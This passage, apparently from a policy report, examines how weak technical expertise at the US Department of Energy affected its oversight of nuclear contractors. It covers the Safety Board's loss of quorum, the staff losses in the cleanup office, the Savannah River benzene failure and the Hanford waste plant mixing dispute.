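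The manager at Oak Ridge got permission from headquarters to fill five safety posts and advertised nationally in trade journals. The response was overwhelming, and the office passed résumés on to other field offices. Within seven months it had added eight people with technical degrees and extensive nuclear backgrounds, including an experienced criticality specialist and six Facility Representatives. That nearly doubled its staff with technical degrees, so it must have started with about nine. In August 1995 a visiting department team judged that the office's expertise had risen significantly.

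Some of the eight transferred from elsewhere in the department, so other offices may have lost staff to Y-12. A single site under public criticism, with headquarters eager to help, is also easier to staff than the whole department. Crawford's other examples were the Atomic Energy Commission and the Board itself. In the 1960s the Commission had built a strong technical staff for its civilian reactor programme, despite a poor reputation and heavy competition from industry. The Board had started with no employees, and 84 per cent of its technical staff had a master's degree or a doctorate by 1996.

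Congress had long allowed the department to hire up to 200 specialists outside the civil service rules, and later raised the limit to 400. The department hired none that way in 1994, so the law was not the main obstacle. Crawford therefore changed how he described the problem. The Board had been telling Congress that the department had difficulty attracting and retaining technical people, and he now said simply that it didn't have enough of them. The evidence from Y-12 supports him on recruitment but doesn't show whether the recruits stayed. Hiring also doesn't solve the problem of the people who can't be removed, who keep their posts and may supervise the newcomers.

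### Galvin's complaint and Crawford's reply

Robert Galvin's task force, which reported to the Secretary in February 1995, called weak technical review the department's "root deficiency", but its report also included a six-page appendix of anecdotes about officials meddling in the national laboratories. In October, a second advisory group proposed cutting paperwork, including paperwork on compliance with environmental, safety and health rules.

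Crawford agreed that cutting administrative burdens was worthwhile, but he worried that readers would remember the anecdotes, forget the root deficiency and conclude that the government should leave its contractors alone. That conclusion would have suited people at the laboratories who had always wanted more freedom, and department managers who found the hiring problem too hard.

Much of the meddling may be explained by officials' lack of technical skill, because an official who can't judge a safety analysis can still ask for another report. The weapons office's draft study found a similar problem in the plants' operating limits, which mixed trivial requirements with important ones and made the important ones easier to overlook. Better engineers would probably have asked for fewer unnecessary reports and trivial requirements.

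Expert government staff would not necessarily have interfered less, though. Naval Reactors has that expertise and still approves almost every detail of its contractors' work. Crawford's proposal would have made clumsy supervision competent, but laboratory scientists who wanted to be left alone would still have disliked it. Their case for being left alone is strongest in open-ended research, where nobody in the government can say in advance what the right answer is, and much weaker in taking a warhead apart at Pantex, where the steps are known and a wrong one could kill people.

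### How a strong board can hide a weak owner

Crawford thought that the Board's own competence was part of the danger. The Board's first recommendation, in 1990, set out step by step what the department should do about training operators for K-Reactor at Savannah River. The department's staff couldn't complete the work, so Board members, staff and consultants spent a great deal of time making sure that the contractor trained its operators properly. Because the Board is small, its other sites got less attention. It then had to do the same as other facilities at Savannah River prepared to start up.

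Each time, the plant probably became safer. But the department no longer fully controlled safety there, and its managers had less reason to fix the weakness because somebody else had made up for it. The Board also became less useful as a second check, because its staff were now judging plans they had helped to write.

The alternative was to hold back and let the department fail, which is hard to justify when the failure might involve a reactor. Crawford did not resolve this. He wanted the Board to keep pressing the department to hire, and to consider asking Congress for a wider role in the department's staffing. He also noted that even a large effort by the Board achieves little if the owner won't act. The Board sent at least seven critical reports on radiation protection at Hanford between 1992 and 1995, and its staff found the same problems there again in November 1995.

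His evidence that the department depended too much on the Board is partly circular. He treated each of the 33 recommendations issued by the end of 1995 as a sign that the department had failed to notice or fix a problem. But the Board decides when to issue a recommendation, so a more assertive Board would have made the department look weaker by this measure. The K-Reactor episode and the borrowed lawyers are better evidence, because in both cases the Board's people were visibly doing the department's work.

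### How the recommendation closed in 1999

Staff cuts in the mid-1990s derailed the department's original plan for Recommendation 93-3, and the department submitted a new one in May 1998. In June 1999 the Board asked it to finish by the end of the fiscal year. Richardson (1999), then Secretary of Energy, sent the closing report in October.

The department's first standard technical qualification programme now covered about 1,800 federal employees. The department had identified 168 senior posts that made up an unbroken chain of responsibility for safety, and had reviewed the background of each person in them. Each office with defence nuclear duties had listed the skills it had to keep. A panel of senior managers oversaw all this and reported to the Deputy Secretary. Thirty people who had completed a scheme for training future technical leaders still worked for the department.

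This was real progress, since in 1993 the department had not known which of its managers were qualified. But the closing report deals almost entirely with programmes, panels and policies. Richardson did not say how many of the 1,800 had met their standards, and included no new study of hiring to compare with the Board's. Several offices had just found that they still had work to do on the qualification programme, and the panel gave them until March 2000. The new system also could not stop a later government from shrinking the qualified workforce.

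### A Board with one member

The Board needs three members for a quorum, which it first lost in October 2023. Patricia Lee, a radiation protection specialist who had spent two decades in leadership roles at Savannah River's laboratory, restored the quorum when she joined in September 2024. The Board lost it again when the chair, Joyce Connery, retired in January 2025. The acting chair, Thomas Summers, finished his term on 18 October 2025 (*DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum*, Nuclear News, 2025). That left Lee as the only member, with a term that runs to October 2027. A 2020 law bars most members from staying past the end of their terms while they wait for a successor.

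As he left, Summers said he understood that the White House was vetting two candidates (Exchange Monitor, *Departing DNFSB acting head cautiously optimistic on watchdog's future*). A month later, the Senate had received no nominations, according to *The Inspector General's Assessment of the Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges* (2025) by NRC OIG, which audits the Board. Lee was still the only member in July 2026 (Exchange Monitor, *DOE still restricting access to federal nuclear defense safety watchdog*).

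The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had warned about this in *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025). With one member, the Board can't issue recommendations or hold hearings. The Secretary of Energy never had to follow the recommendations but did have to respond to them. Before he left, Summers delegated some powers to senior staff, including the power to require reports from the Energy Department.

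The Board lost much of its authority but kept most of its technical staff. It had 106 employees in October 2025, and the White House supported a larger budget. About 300 people applied for two inspector posts, which again suggests that Crawford was right about recruitment.

The department soon became less forthcoming. In the March 2026 memorandum, officials told field offices to refer a request from the Board to more senior staff if they thought it might exceed the Board's legal powers. They argued that some Board staff had asked for too much, and that the Board had no right to see draft rules or information on the safety of the weapons themselves. The Board replied that the law entitles it to any access it considers necessary, and that Congress had amended the law after the department took a similar position in 2018. Some officials also cited the Board's lack of a quorum as a reason for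 not answering.

In its July report to Congress, DNFSB (2026) listed eight explicit refusals in six months, after none in the previous report. The Board had been unable to review the electrical testers at Pantex that help keep stray current out of nuclear explosives. The department hadn't given the Board a briefing it requested a year earlier on changes to the department's workforce. In November, Neugeboren (2026) reported that the Board still lacked full access to the department's site in Nevada.

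### The cleanup office loses a third of its staff

The Department of Energy's Office of Environmental Management cleans up the waste from decades of weapons production, mostly through contractors. It was short of staff before the recent cuts. GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2024) counted 263 vacancies at the end of fiscal year 2023 and cited the department's own assessments, which linked staffing problems to failed projects, delays, cost overruns and workplace accidents. Those assessments are internal judgments, and nobody has measured how many of the accidents a full staff would have prevented.

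Two years later the vacancy rate had risen from 17 to 45 per cent, according to GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026). Nuclear News (2026) reports that the office shrank from 1,272 people to 856. It lost 409 people in 2025, 312 of them through a government-wide scheme that encouraged federal employees to resign. Those who left included 180 engineers, scientists and other staff in posts that GAO classes as mission-critical. In December 2025, officials told the auditors that 59 posts especially important to safety were vacant and that the remaining staff might burn out. More than half the posts for nuclear engineers were vacant, according to NOTUS.

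Another 299 employees, or 35 per cent, will be able to retire by the end of 2030. The figure in 2023 was 44 per cent, but the most likely reason for the fall is that many of the older staff have already left.

The office has approval to hire 174 people, fewer than half the number who left in 2025. Some will come from elsewhere in the department, as at Y-12, and many will need a year or more of training before they can work as Facility Representatives or direct projects. The auditors found that new staff at Hanford struggled to make up for the knowledge lost when experienced staff left, according to Exchange Monitor's *Weapons Complex Monitor Vol. 37 No. 20*. The office has also proposed a new target of 950 staff, which would put its vacancy rate at about 10 per cent even if it hired no one.

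A smaller office might be enough if much of its old work was the kind of paperwork that Galvin's task force disliked. But the departures depended largely on who chose to resign, so the scheme had no way to retain the people who knew the most about a particular tank or treatment plant.

### Contractors at work while their overseers were at home

The National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the department's weapons plants, has also been losing staff. Setty (2026), in *GAO Finds Workforce Slump In Nuclear Weapons Agency*, reported in October that its number of mission-critical employees was still falling while its workload was at its highest since the Cold War.

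When Congress failed to pass a budget in the autumn of 2025, the agency sent most of its federal employees home, for the first time in recent history. Its contractors kept working with nuclear materials. Each of the agency's seven field offices decided which employees were essential. Six eventually kept some Facility Representatives on, but their duties did not necessarily match the contractors' work. In a letter of 22 April 2026, DNFSB (2026) told the Secretary that some contractors had carried out significant work with little day-to-day observation by any federal official.

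The letter mentions no accident during the shutdown, but a few quiet weeks are very little evidence that the contractors could manage alone for a while, because accidents are rare and fewer people were there to notice a near miss. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission treats its resident inspectors at power stations as essential in a shutdown, and the Board does the same with its own at the weapons plants. In 1992 the Board made a formal recommendation about the department's Facility Representatives. In 2026 its only member could not make another, so she put her advice in the letter.

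## Savannah River: a waste process that neither owner nor contractor understood

The Savannah River Site in South Carolina made material for American nuclear weapons, and by the early 1980s it had tens of millions of gallons of highly radioactive waste in underground tanks. The Department of Energy and its contractor chose a chemical process to separate the most dangerous part. After spending about $489 million, they suspended the process in 1998 because it gave off an explosive gas for reasons neither had understood. The department had too few qualified people overseeing the work, as Crawford would have expected, and it had continued the project despite a plain warning from experts in 1993.

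### How the process was supposed to work

Most of the waste was salty liquid, and only about a tenth of that liquid was highly radioactive, mainly because of caesium. The department was building a plant to melt the most radioactive waste into glass, at a lifetime cost of roughly $3 million a canister. If the site could first remove the caesium, it could mix the remaining liquid with cement and leave it on site. Westinghouse, the contractor from 1989, estimated that turning all the liquid into glass would take another 118,000 canisters and cost more than $75 billion, according to GAO's *Nuclear Waste* (1999).

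The chosen method was In-Tank Precipitation. Operators would pump the liquid into an existing 1.3-million-gallon tank and add sodium tetraphenylborate, which combines with caesium to form a salt that barely dissolves. The salt drops out of the liquid as fine solids that a filter can catch. Potassium drops out too, and the waste contained about 120 times as much potassium as caesium, so most of the chemical would react with potassium. Operators therefore had to add more than enough for both, which left a surplus in the tank.

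Each tetraphenylborate ion has four rings of carbon and hydrogen attached to a boron atom. When the ion breaks up, the rings can become benzene, which is toxic and can explode when mixed with air. Nitrogen flowing through the space above the liquid was meant to keep the oxygen concentration too low for a fire. The safety of this method depended on how much benzene formed and how quickly it left the liquid.

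### The 1983 test

DuPont, which ran the site until 1989, tested the process on about 500,000 gallons of real waste in 1983. The caesium separated well. Operators then washed the solids with 183,000 gallons of water while the mixing pumps were running, and for six hours the benzene level in the tank exceeded what the instruments could measure. The analysts judged the process a success and recommended investigating the source of the benzene.

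The resulting theory was that radiation slowly broke down the tetraphenylborate, that some of the benzene stayed trapped in the crystals, and that the wash water released it by dissolving them. Experiments at the University of Florida in the mid-1980s seemed to confirm this, but under conditions unlike those in the tank. In 1987 the site's own laboratory imitated the tank more closely and found almost no trapped benzene. It again found almost none in 1994, as did the Georgia Institute of Technology. Robinson, Sanders and colleagues (1997), who reconstructed this history for the Safety Board in *Savannah River Site In-Tank Precipitation Facility Benzene Generation*, found that nobody had checked whether the pumps, rather than the water, had released the benzene in 1983.

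Most of the later bench tests also used non-radioactive simulated waste. It contained only what the chemists thought to include, so it could easily have lacked other substances in the real tanks that might attack the tetraphenylborate.

The planners' estimates for further research reflect their confidence in precipitation. The main alternative was ion exchange, in which the liquid flows through a bed of resin that captures the caesium. GAO's *Nuclear Waste* (1992) reports that ion exchange was $19 million cheaper to build and run in a 1983 comparison. But planners thought it needed at least $20 million of further development, while precipitation needed only $1 million to $2 million.

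### Warnings in 1992 and 1993

In 1985 the department expected to build the precipitation facility for $32 million and start it in 1988. By 1992 the estimate was $92 million, and more than half of the increase was for reducing benzene hazards and adding fire protection. That year GAO recommended that the department compare the process with ion exchange again, because a DuPont researcher had found a resin ten times more efficient than the old one.

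In June 1993 a technical review team from the department's headquarters, known as the Red Team, reported that the chemistry was not adequately understood and that the process seemed to cause more problems than it solved. Westinghouse was skipping the usual steps for a new chemical process, which are to finish developing it and then prove it in a pilot plant before building at full scale. The team urged the department to consider alternatives. It also found that the department's Savannah River office lacked the personnel for adequate oversight, so its staff mostly reacted to problems as they came up. It is unclear from GAO's summary of the finding whether the office needed more people or people with different training.

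The department had already tried to strengthen the management. In 1991 it and Westinghouse began putting people with commercial nuclear experience into key posts, including manager of the precipitation project. Power-reactor experience was relevant to procedures and training, but much less so to how an organic chemical would react in a tank of mixed waste. Two years later the Red Team complained that nobody was managing the start-up as that of a first-of-a-kind chemical plant.

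Officials at Savannah River told GAO that they had considered the warnings but had reasons to continue. They said the ion exchange process then running at a site in New York would not have worked well on their waste, and a resin that should work on it became available only in late 1995. Comparisons made between 1992 and 1994 found that every option had risks and that precipitation would cost less. The officials also believed they had solved the benzene problem. In 1994 a Westinghouse review committee agreed, concluding that the process was well understood.

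Some of the evidence against that belief had been forgotten. An engineer told GAO that few people knew the 1983 benzene reading had gone off the scale, and two managers who joined the project in 1997 had never heard of it. DuPont's departure in 1989 may have contributed, although GAO doesn't blame the change of contractor.

### What the department's evaluators could see

About every six months, the department evaluated Westinghouse to set its incentive fee. In 14 of the 16 evaluations between April 1990 and March 1998, it recorded weaknesses in the contractor's management or in planning for the precipitation project. Westinghouse still received an average of 69 percent of the available fee from 1990 to 1997, or about $3 million each time. GAO found no sign that the project's problems reduced the fee until 1998, when the department, which had already suspended the project, deducted $1 million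 because the plant was not running.

The 69 percent covered the whole high-level waste programme, so it was not a grade for this project. Losing nearly a third of its fee did penalise the contractor, though apparently not for its work on this project.

GAO printed examples of the evaluations from the whole period. Those written before the plant started up concern missed dates, weak schedules, cost overruns and poor training. One from early 1993 mentions trouble with equipment for removing benzene, but as a cause of delay. In none of them did the evaluators consider whether the theory of where the benzene came from was right. A capable manager who knew no chemistry could have written nearly all of them, and they put pressure on Westinghouse to start sooner. They are a good example of the "management oversight" that Krahn had complained about.

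### Start-up, September to December 1995

In July 1994 the Board's staff found that Westinghouse had classed a vapour explosion in the tank as "incredible", meaning too unlikely to include in the safety analysis. According to De La Paz's *Report on Review of Safety Analyses for the Tank Farms* (1994), this classification depended on operators having at least three days to restore the ventilation if it failed.

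The safety analysis also assumed that benzene would mix evenly into the gas above the liquid. A consultant from the University of California, Berkeley, who reviewed this assumption for Westinghouse, warned that benzene might instead settle in a layer on the surface. According to Lowe (1995), *Savannah River Site (SRS) -- In-Tank Precipitation (ITP) Safety Envelope Review Trip Report*, the Board's staff wanted the question resolved before start-up, but Westinghouse said that start-up did not depend on it.

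By August 1995 a committee of outside experts had concluded that a layer should not form in the first cycle of operation, though the margin might be small. Westinghouse was installing two poles to sample the gas at several heights. In *Savannah River Site In-Tank Precipitation Facility Safety Envelope Review*, Moyle (1995) praised the poles and urged the site to keep using them, but did not ask for a delay.

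The department had meanwhile sent its own team to judge whether the plant was ready. Davis (1995), in *Review of the Department of Energy Operational Readiness Review*, reports that the team had the required experience and found 18 problems to fix before start-up. The main ones did not include the chemistry but concerned matters such as shift managers' knowledge of safety limits, incomplete training and unfinished safety documents. Davis thought fixing the 18 problems and following a proper test plan should make the plant ready.

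Operators began in September 1995 with 130,000 gallons of waste and 37,300 gallons of sodium tetraphenylborate solution. They added too much of the solution because they had planned around the highest of several uncertain measurements of potassium. In October they ran the mixing pumps three times, and the benzene rose each time while they ran. The peak increased from 60 parts per million in the first test to 320 in the third. Adding water did not raise the benzene, which was hard to reconcile with the theory of trapped benzene.

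They then heated the tank to 52°C for another test, which may have contributed to what followed. On 1 December they ran all four pumps at once for about three and a half hours, although a 1994 analysis had advised against it. They stopped the pumps when benzene reached about 2,000 parts per million, roughly a tenth of the concentration at which it would burn. But Robinson and colleagues calculated that if the ventilation had failed during the run, a thin flammable layer would have formed on the surface in about two minutes, rather than the three days given in the safety analysis.

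Some 9,600 kilograms of surplus tetraphenylborate had broken down, producing about 8,500 kilograms of benzene. Almost all the benzene had stayed in the liquid by luck, since nothing in the design kept it there. The site estimated that an explosion in the tank could expose a worker 100 metres away to about 16,000 rem, many times a fatal dose, and someone outside the site to 26 rem.

The Berkeley consultant was also right. On 5 March 1996 operators ran one pump slowly to clear some benzene, but stopped it after 14 minutes because the reading had jumped. An expert panel later concluded that a layer no more than a foot thick, containing about 30 per cent benzene, had already formed on the surface. The ventilation system had been cutting out about once a week.

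### The Board's letter and Recommendation 96-1

In January 1996 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (1996) told the department that the events showed a "basic lack of understanding" of how tetraphenylborate broke down and released benzene. It wanted no more waste or tetraphenylborate added to the tank until the site understood both processes. The department agreed in March and suspended operations.

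Within months Westinghouse was planning new tests, including one that would add fresh waste and a large amount of tetraphenylborate. Westinghouse and the department's local office had decided that planned safety upgrades could wait until after the tests. Meanwhile, a laboratory experiment had suggested that the solid caesium and potassium salts could break down as well as the dissolved surplus. There was far more of the solid, so it could produce a very large amount of benzene.

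In Recommendation 96-1, issued on 14 August 1996, the Board accepted a small test with a few hundred gallons of the chemical. It advised against the large test until researchers had identified the important catalysts (substances that speed up a reaction) and explained how the liquid held and released benzene. The text of the recommendation is in the National Research Council's *Alternatives for High-Level Waste Salt Processing at the Savannah River Site* (2000).

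The department postponed the large test. In its reply, the Department of Energy (1996) conceded that the University of Florida work had never systematically examined every possible source of benzene. It suspected that poor control of temperature and catalysts explained the worrying experiment. By January 1998, though, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (1998) reported that research had shown that the solids were a significant source of benzene and had identified important catalysts. Copper, along with other metals in the waste, was suspected early on as a catalyst. The department suspended the project in February.

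### The auditors' other explanations

GAO's 1999 report blamed weak management by the contractor and weak oversight by the department above all, but it listed several other causes.

The department and its contractor had begun building before they finished the design, because they wanted the process ready to supply the glass plant. They expected to solve problems as they arose. This wasted money, but finishing the design first would not have helped much by itself, because the design would have rested on the same mistaken theory. The lack of a pilot plant mattered more. Officials said a lack of funds had forced them to go straight from laboratory tests to full scale. A pilot plant running on real waste would have had a fair chance of showing the breakdown in a small tank.

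The department also paid for the project out of operating funds instead of construction funds. Congress therefore saw less of it, because large construction projects were listed separately in the budget and reviewed regularly. GAO objected in 1992, but the department kept the arrangement because it always expected to solve the technical problems soon. Members of Congress would not have detected a catalyst, but if they had seen the cost rise, they might have asked for the comparison with ion exchange that GAO wanted.

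The $32 million estimate covered only construction of the precipitation facility, while the $489 million also includes testing, operation and several supporting plants. Construction of the facility alone finally cost $157 million, about five times the estimate.

The department said in its defence that no proven technology existed for this waste and that safety standards were changing during construction. GAO accepted both points but still called management and oversight the primary factor.

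All of these causes are consistent with a shortage of expertise. An owner is more likely to skip the pilot plant, and to keep expecting a quick solution, if nobody on its staff can tell how much of the chemistry is still not understood. But even an expert owner would have faced schedule pressure, because the glass plant cost more than $2 billion and the old tanks were deteriorating.

### Would a qualified owner have stopped?

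By 1987 a department with good chemists of its own would have had reason to doubt the theory, which explained the 1983 test but had failed under realistic conditions. A demanding customer, in Crawford's sense, would have refused to build on the theory until the contractor explained the failure. Finding the answer need not have taken long. Westinghouse reproduced the breakdown in a laboratory by April 1996, about four months after the release, using simulated waste with extra copper and heat. The task was easier by then because the chemists knew that something other than radiation was involved.

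Many qualified people had accepted the radiation theory, however, including the university researchers, Westinghouse's review committee, and the Board's staff, whose judgment was independent and generally good. Lowe stated the theory as fact in the same report that warned about the benzene layer. The staff did better than the department because they distrusted the numbers. They wanted the site to keep its most cautious estimate of benzene until it had data from the tank, and to measure the gas at several heights, but they did not object to starting.

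The 1993 review is harder to fit into Crawford's account, because the Red Team supplied the expertise that the local office lacked and the work still went on. One explanation is that an owner needs its own experts to use outside advice. Officials who couldn't follow the chemistry had to weigh a visiting team's doubts against the plan of a contractor who was there every day. Another is that the department was committed to the process and would have continued whoever was on its staff. The evidence does not separate the two well, but officials' statements to GAO favour the first. They describe a sincere belief that the benzene problem was solved, and nobody inside the project seems to have understood the danger and been overruled.

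A qualified owner would probably have insisted on small tests with real waste before 1995, and those would probably have exposed the problem. It is less likely that the owner would have cancelled the project in 1993, when the alternatives also had serious problems and the Red Team had asked only for a new comparison.

### The replacement

Westinghouse considered 142 technologies and in October 1998 recommended using the same chemical in much smaller tanks, where the waste would spend about a day instead of weeks. This time the department did not follow its contractor. Ten of its own staff at Savannah River reviewed the recommendation and decided that the evidence was too weak to choose one technology, and headquarters agreed to keep three options open.

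A year later the National Research Council found that the chemistry was still poorly understood and that the contractor seemed to be working towards an engineering solution based on untested assumptions (Jones 2000, *Uncertainties and Management Problems Have Hindered Cleanup at Two Nuclear Waste Sites*). In 2001 the department chose a different method, which uses an organic solvent to extract the caesium from the liquid. The plant that uses it, the Salt Waste Processing Facility, began treating radioactive waste in 2020, thirty-two years after the original start date. Leftover tetraphenylborate kept the tank used for the 1995 start-up out of service for more than a decade.

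## Hanford: a waste plant whose government engineers objected

The Department of Energy had too few people at Savannah River who could question the contractor's chemistry. At the Hanford site in Washington state, where it has spent a quarter of a century on a larger waste plant, the department had engineers who could find fault with the contractor's design. They did so for years, and in 2012 their head asked his superiors to take the design away from the contractor.

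### The tanks and the plant

Hanford made plutonium for nuclear weapons from the 1940s to the 1980s. The most dangerous waste, about 56 million gallons, went into 177 underground tanks. According to GAO's *Hanford Waste Treatment Plant* (2012), the Department of Energy knows or assumes that 67 of the 149 oldest tanks have leaked, and some of the contamination has reached the groundwater near the Columbia River. Much of the solid waste has settled into a sludge as thick as peanut butter.

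Between 1989 and 2000 the department spent about $740 million on three plans for the tanks and abandoned all of them. Under the last plan, a company would have received a fixed price per canister and paid for any cost overruns itself. In December 2000 the department instead hired the engineering company Bechtel to design and build the Waste Treatment Plant, agreeing to reimburse its costs and pay extra fees for meeting targets.

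The plant is meant to turn the waste into glass. In the original design, a twelve-storey pretreatment building separates the waste into two streams. The high-level stream contains more than 95 per cent of the radioactivity in less than 10 per cent of the volume, and the low-activity stream is the rest. Each stream goes to its own building, where melters mix it with molten glass and pour it into steel containers.

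Some of the tanks and pipes would sit in sealed rooms called "black cells", which nobody could enter once the plant was running. That equipment had to last 40 years without repair, so engineers had to find any mistake in it before start-up.

### Building before the design was finished

The department let construction begin before the design was finished, as it had at In-Tank Precipitation, but at Hanford this was the explicit plan. Bechtel would develop the technology, design the plant and build it, all at the same time. The department argued that this made one company responsible for a design that worked and allowed construction to start early on the parts that were ready.

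Nuclear industry guidelines suggest finishing at least 90 per cent of a plant's design before construction starts. In 2007, several years into construction, the Department of Energy assessed 21 of the Hanford plant's critical technologies and found that 14 were less ready than its own guidance calls for before building begins. By late 2012 the plant was more than 55 per cent built but only about 80 per cent designed. In 2010 the department had barred designing and building new first-of-a-kind plants at the same time, but the Hanford project had already started.

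Under the 2000 contract, the plant was to cost $4.3 billion and be complete in 2011. By April 2006 the estimate was about $11 billion. Testifying to Congress for GAO, Aloise (2006, *Hanford Waste Treatment Plant*) said that about $2 billion of the increase came from Bechtel's mistakes, such as underestimating the price of steel. Technical problems had added another $1.4 billion. The department then raised the estimate to $12.3 billion, with completion in 2019. In August 2023 it estimated $18.5 billion by 2027, which GAO reports covers only the design and part of the construction. Nobody can estimate the full cost until the department decides how to treat the high-level waste.

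Building early also made it more expensive to accept an objection, because managers would have to scrap an installed vessel and explain the delay instead of revising a drawing. Bechtel made 38 vessels fitted with a new kind of mixer and installed 27 of them before it could verify that they would all work. By 2012 it was considering scrapping between five and ten.

### Why nobody could settle the mixing dispute on paper

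The waste in the vessels had to be mixed so that its solids would not settle. Bechtel chose pulse jet mixers, which suck waste up into a tube and use compressed air to shoot it back down. They suit a sealed room because they have no moving parts inside the vessel. Engineers had used them for other materials, but never for waste with so much solid in it.

Some particles in the Hanford waste, including some of the plutonium, are dense and sink fast. In January 2010 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board warned that the mixers lacked the power to keep the fastest-sinking ones moving. Plutonium could then collect at the bottom of a vessel until there was enough for an accidental chain reaction. Radiation also breaks down water in the waste and produces hydrogen, which a layer of sediment can trap and later release in a burst. The layer could also interfere with the instruments that control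 the mixers. A later Department of Energy paper quotes the Board's concern that sediment would make the mixers' jets less effective, so that a thin layer could grow into a thick one.

Disagreement over what counted as mixed was the first obstacle to settling the matter. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which tested the mixers for the project, predicted that some vessels would not mix adequately. The project team then changed the criterion from requiring the jets to lift all the solids off the bottom to requiring only that they clear the bottom. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Pulse Jet Mixing at the Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant* (2010) describes these events and quotes the laboratory's view that the change was a significant reduction.

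The mixers passed further tests against the new criterion, but those tests used simulated waste. The laboratory thought the real waste might mix less well. Nobody could easily check, because the department had no comprehensive data on what was in each tank.

The tests were also small, and nobody had established how to scale up their results. Suppose, for illustration, that the jet speed needed to lift a particle grows as the tank's diameter raised to some power *a*. Going from a quarter-size tank to a full-size one then multiplies the required speed by 4^*a*, which is about 1.3 if *a* is 0.2 and about 1.6 if *a* is 0.33. Designers who assumed 0.2 when the true value was 0.33 would build jets about a sixth too slow. Theory can suggest a range for *a*, but narrowing it takes tests at several sizes. Computer simulations could not settle the question, because engineers had to validate them against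 large tests that had not yet happened.

In its final reply to the Board in June 2011, the Department of Energy (2011) said it would prevent chain reactions by limiting the waste the plant accepted, and would also run a large-scale test. The limits would work only if operators could take representative samples of the waste. A sample from a badly mixed tank tends to miss the largest and densest particles, which the limits were meant to keep out. The plan therefore assumed good mixing and sampling in the feed tanks, which nobody had demonstrated either.

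Frank Russo, Bechtel's project director, told the trade magazine ENR that newly declassified data on plutonium oxide in the waste had forced the company to revisit earlier decisions. Bechtel could not have designed for particles it did not know about, but not knowing what was in the waste was also a reason not to install the vessels so early.

### Who had the authority to decide

GAO recommended in 2004 that the department resolve the mixing problem before building any further. The department agreed and slowed construction of the two affected buildings. *Resolution of Technical Issues at the Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant* (Hamel, Holton and Wheeler, 2017) reports that in 2006 an outside review team found 28 technical weaknesses in the plant's design or future operation. In 2010, after Bechtel ran more tests, the department announced that it had solved the mixing problem and went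 ahead with construction.

The Board, the laboratory and the department's own engineers at Hanford still disagreed. In July 2010, a panel of university experts under contract to the department had also warned that the lack of tests at or near full size was a large risk. None of these critics could stop the work. The laboratory was advising the project, the Board could only make recommendations, and the local engineers reported to managers who were legally required to start the plant by 2019. The Secretary of Energy, Steven Chu, could overrule those managers, and in December 2010 the Board urged him to act on its recommendation without waiting for the usual plan. In late 2011 the department reversed itself, told Bechtel to prove that the mixers would work, and suspended work on parts of the pretreatment and high-level buildings.

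By then the department had paid for the solution. GAO found that since 2009 Bechtel had received $24.2 million, or 63 per cent of an incentive fee, partly for resolving the mixing problem. The contract gave the department no way to recover a fee for work that later proved inadequate. The fee also gave Bechtel a strong reason to want the question closed. According to *Can Bechtel Get the Job Done at the Hanford Site?*, by the watchdog group POGO, an email from Russo that came out in court proceedings included the line "Declare failure (of the mixing issue) and our $50 mil goes away".

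The technical argument continued after the reversal. The Board closed its recommendation in January 2014, after the Department of Energy changed its testing plans. The department announced in *Three major technical issues resolved at Hanford plant* (2017) that some design work on the pretreatment building could resume. Eight months later, a new technical report from the Board listed more work to do on hydrogen and chain reactions in the vessels, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB Cites Shortcomings in EM Strategy for Pretreatment at WTP* (2017).

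### What happened to contractor staff who raised concerns

Walter Tamosaitis managed a team of scientists on the project for URS, a Bechtel subcontractor. In 2010 he questioned whether Bechtel had met the milestone on which a large bonus depended. URS removed him from the project and, according to POGO, did so at Bechtel's request. His lawyer said he ended up in a basement cubicle with no meaningful work, according to EHS Today's *Safety Board Says Hanford Site Has 'Atmosphere Adverse' to Safety* (2011).

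Tamosaitis wrote to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board on 16 July 2010, and it opened an investigation that month. In June 2011 the Board concluded that managers in both the department and the contractor companies deterred people from reporting technical safety concerns promptly. The second of its two findings, as listed in Parsons (2012), is that these managers "Suppress Technical Dissent". An employee had told the Board that managers used the phrase "contract minimum" to refuse changes, and that superiors overruled the best engineering manager on the project. That is one person's account, but the department's own assessment, summarised by GAO, found a similar but milder problem. Most staff thought that safety was a high priority, but a significant number were reluctant to raise concerns about the design, either because managers did not welcome them or for fear of retaliation.

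Cascade PBS (2012) reports that two other managers also took legal action, alleging retaliation. Donna Busche was another subcontractor manager on the project, and Shelly Doss worked on the tanks rather than for Bechtel's project. ExchangeMonitor (2019) reported that the Board closed its recommendation on safety culture in July 2019 and that its chairman wrote that the department had adequately dealt with the causes.

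Retaliation against contractor staff also makes government engineers less effective. The engineers can review only what they see, and much of what they need to know starts as a concern among the people doing the design.

### Gary Brunson's memoranda

Gary Brunson directed the engineering division for the plant in the department's local office. In 2012 that office had 54 federal employees supporting the project, while Bechtel (2012) put the whole workforce at 3,000. On 23 August Brunson sent his superiors a 23-page memorandum with 34 examples of what he considered bad advice or design from Bechtel. He called some of Bechtel's solutions unsafe or unworkable and some of its information wrong.

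Several of his examples concerned mixing. Bechtel had tested some mixing tanks with liquids alone, although the waste would be as thick as ketchup. Brunson also thought that a pinhole leak could release a fatal concentration of gas into an occupied area within seconds, and that Bechtel had not dealt properly with corrosion in buried pipes. He concluded that the company was "not competent to complete their role as the design authority", the body that decides whether a design is acceptable. He wanted the department to give that role to an independent contractor immediately.

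Department engineers had been finding problems at a nearly constant rate since 2008, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DOE Official Who Criticized Bechtel's Performance at WTP Reverses Retirement Plans* (2014). Brunson took this as a sign that Bechtel's design process was at fault and that old problems were going unresolved. The first inference is reasonable, since a company that learns from its errors should make fewer of them. The second is weaker, because engineers reviewing new drawings could find new problems at a steady rate while the company fixed the earlier ones.

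Russo replied that the issues were not new, that Bechtel and the department had been working through them together, some for a decade, and that hundreds of independent experts had validated the solutions. He told ENR that the department had agreed to every decision Bechtel made. If that is right, some of the blame shifts from Bechtel to the department, whose managers had been approving designs that their own engineers thought unsound. It would also resemble the situation Crawford had warned about, in which a customer is so involved in the contractor's choices that it can no longer judge them.

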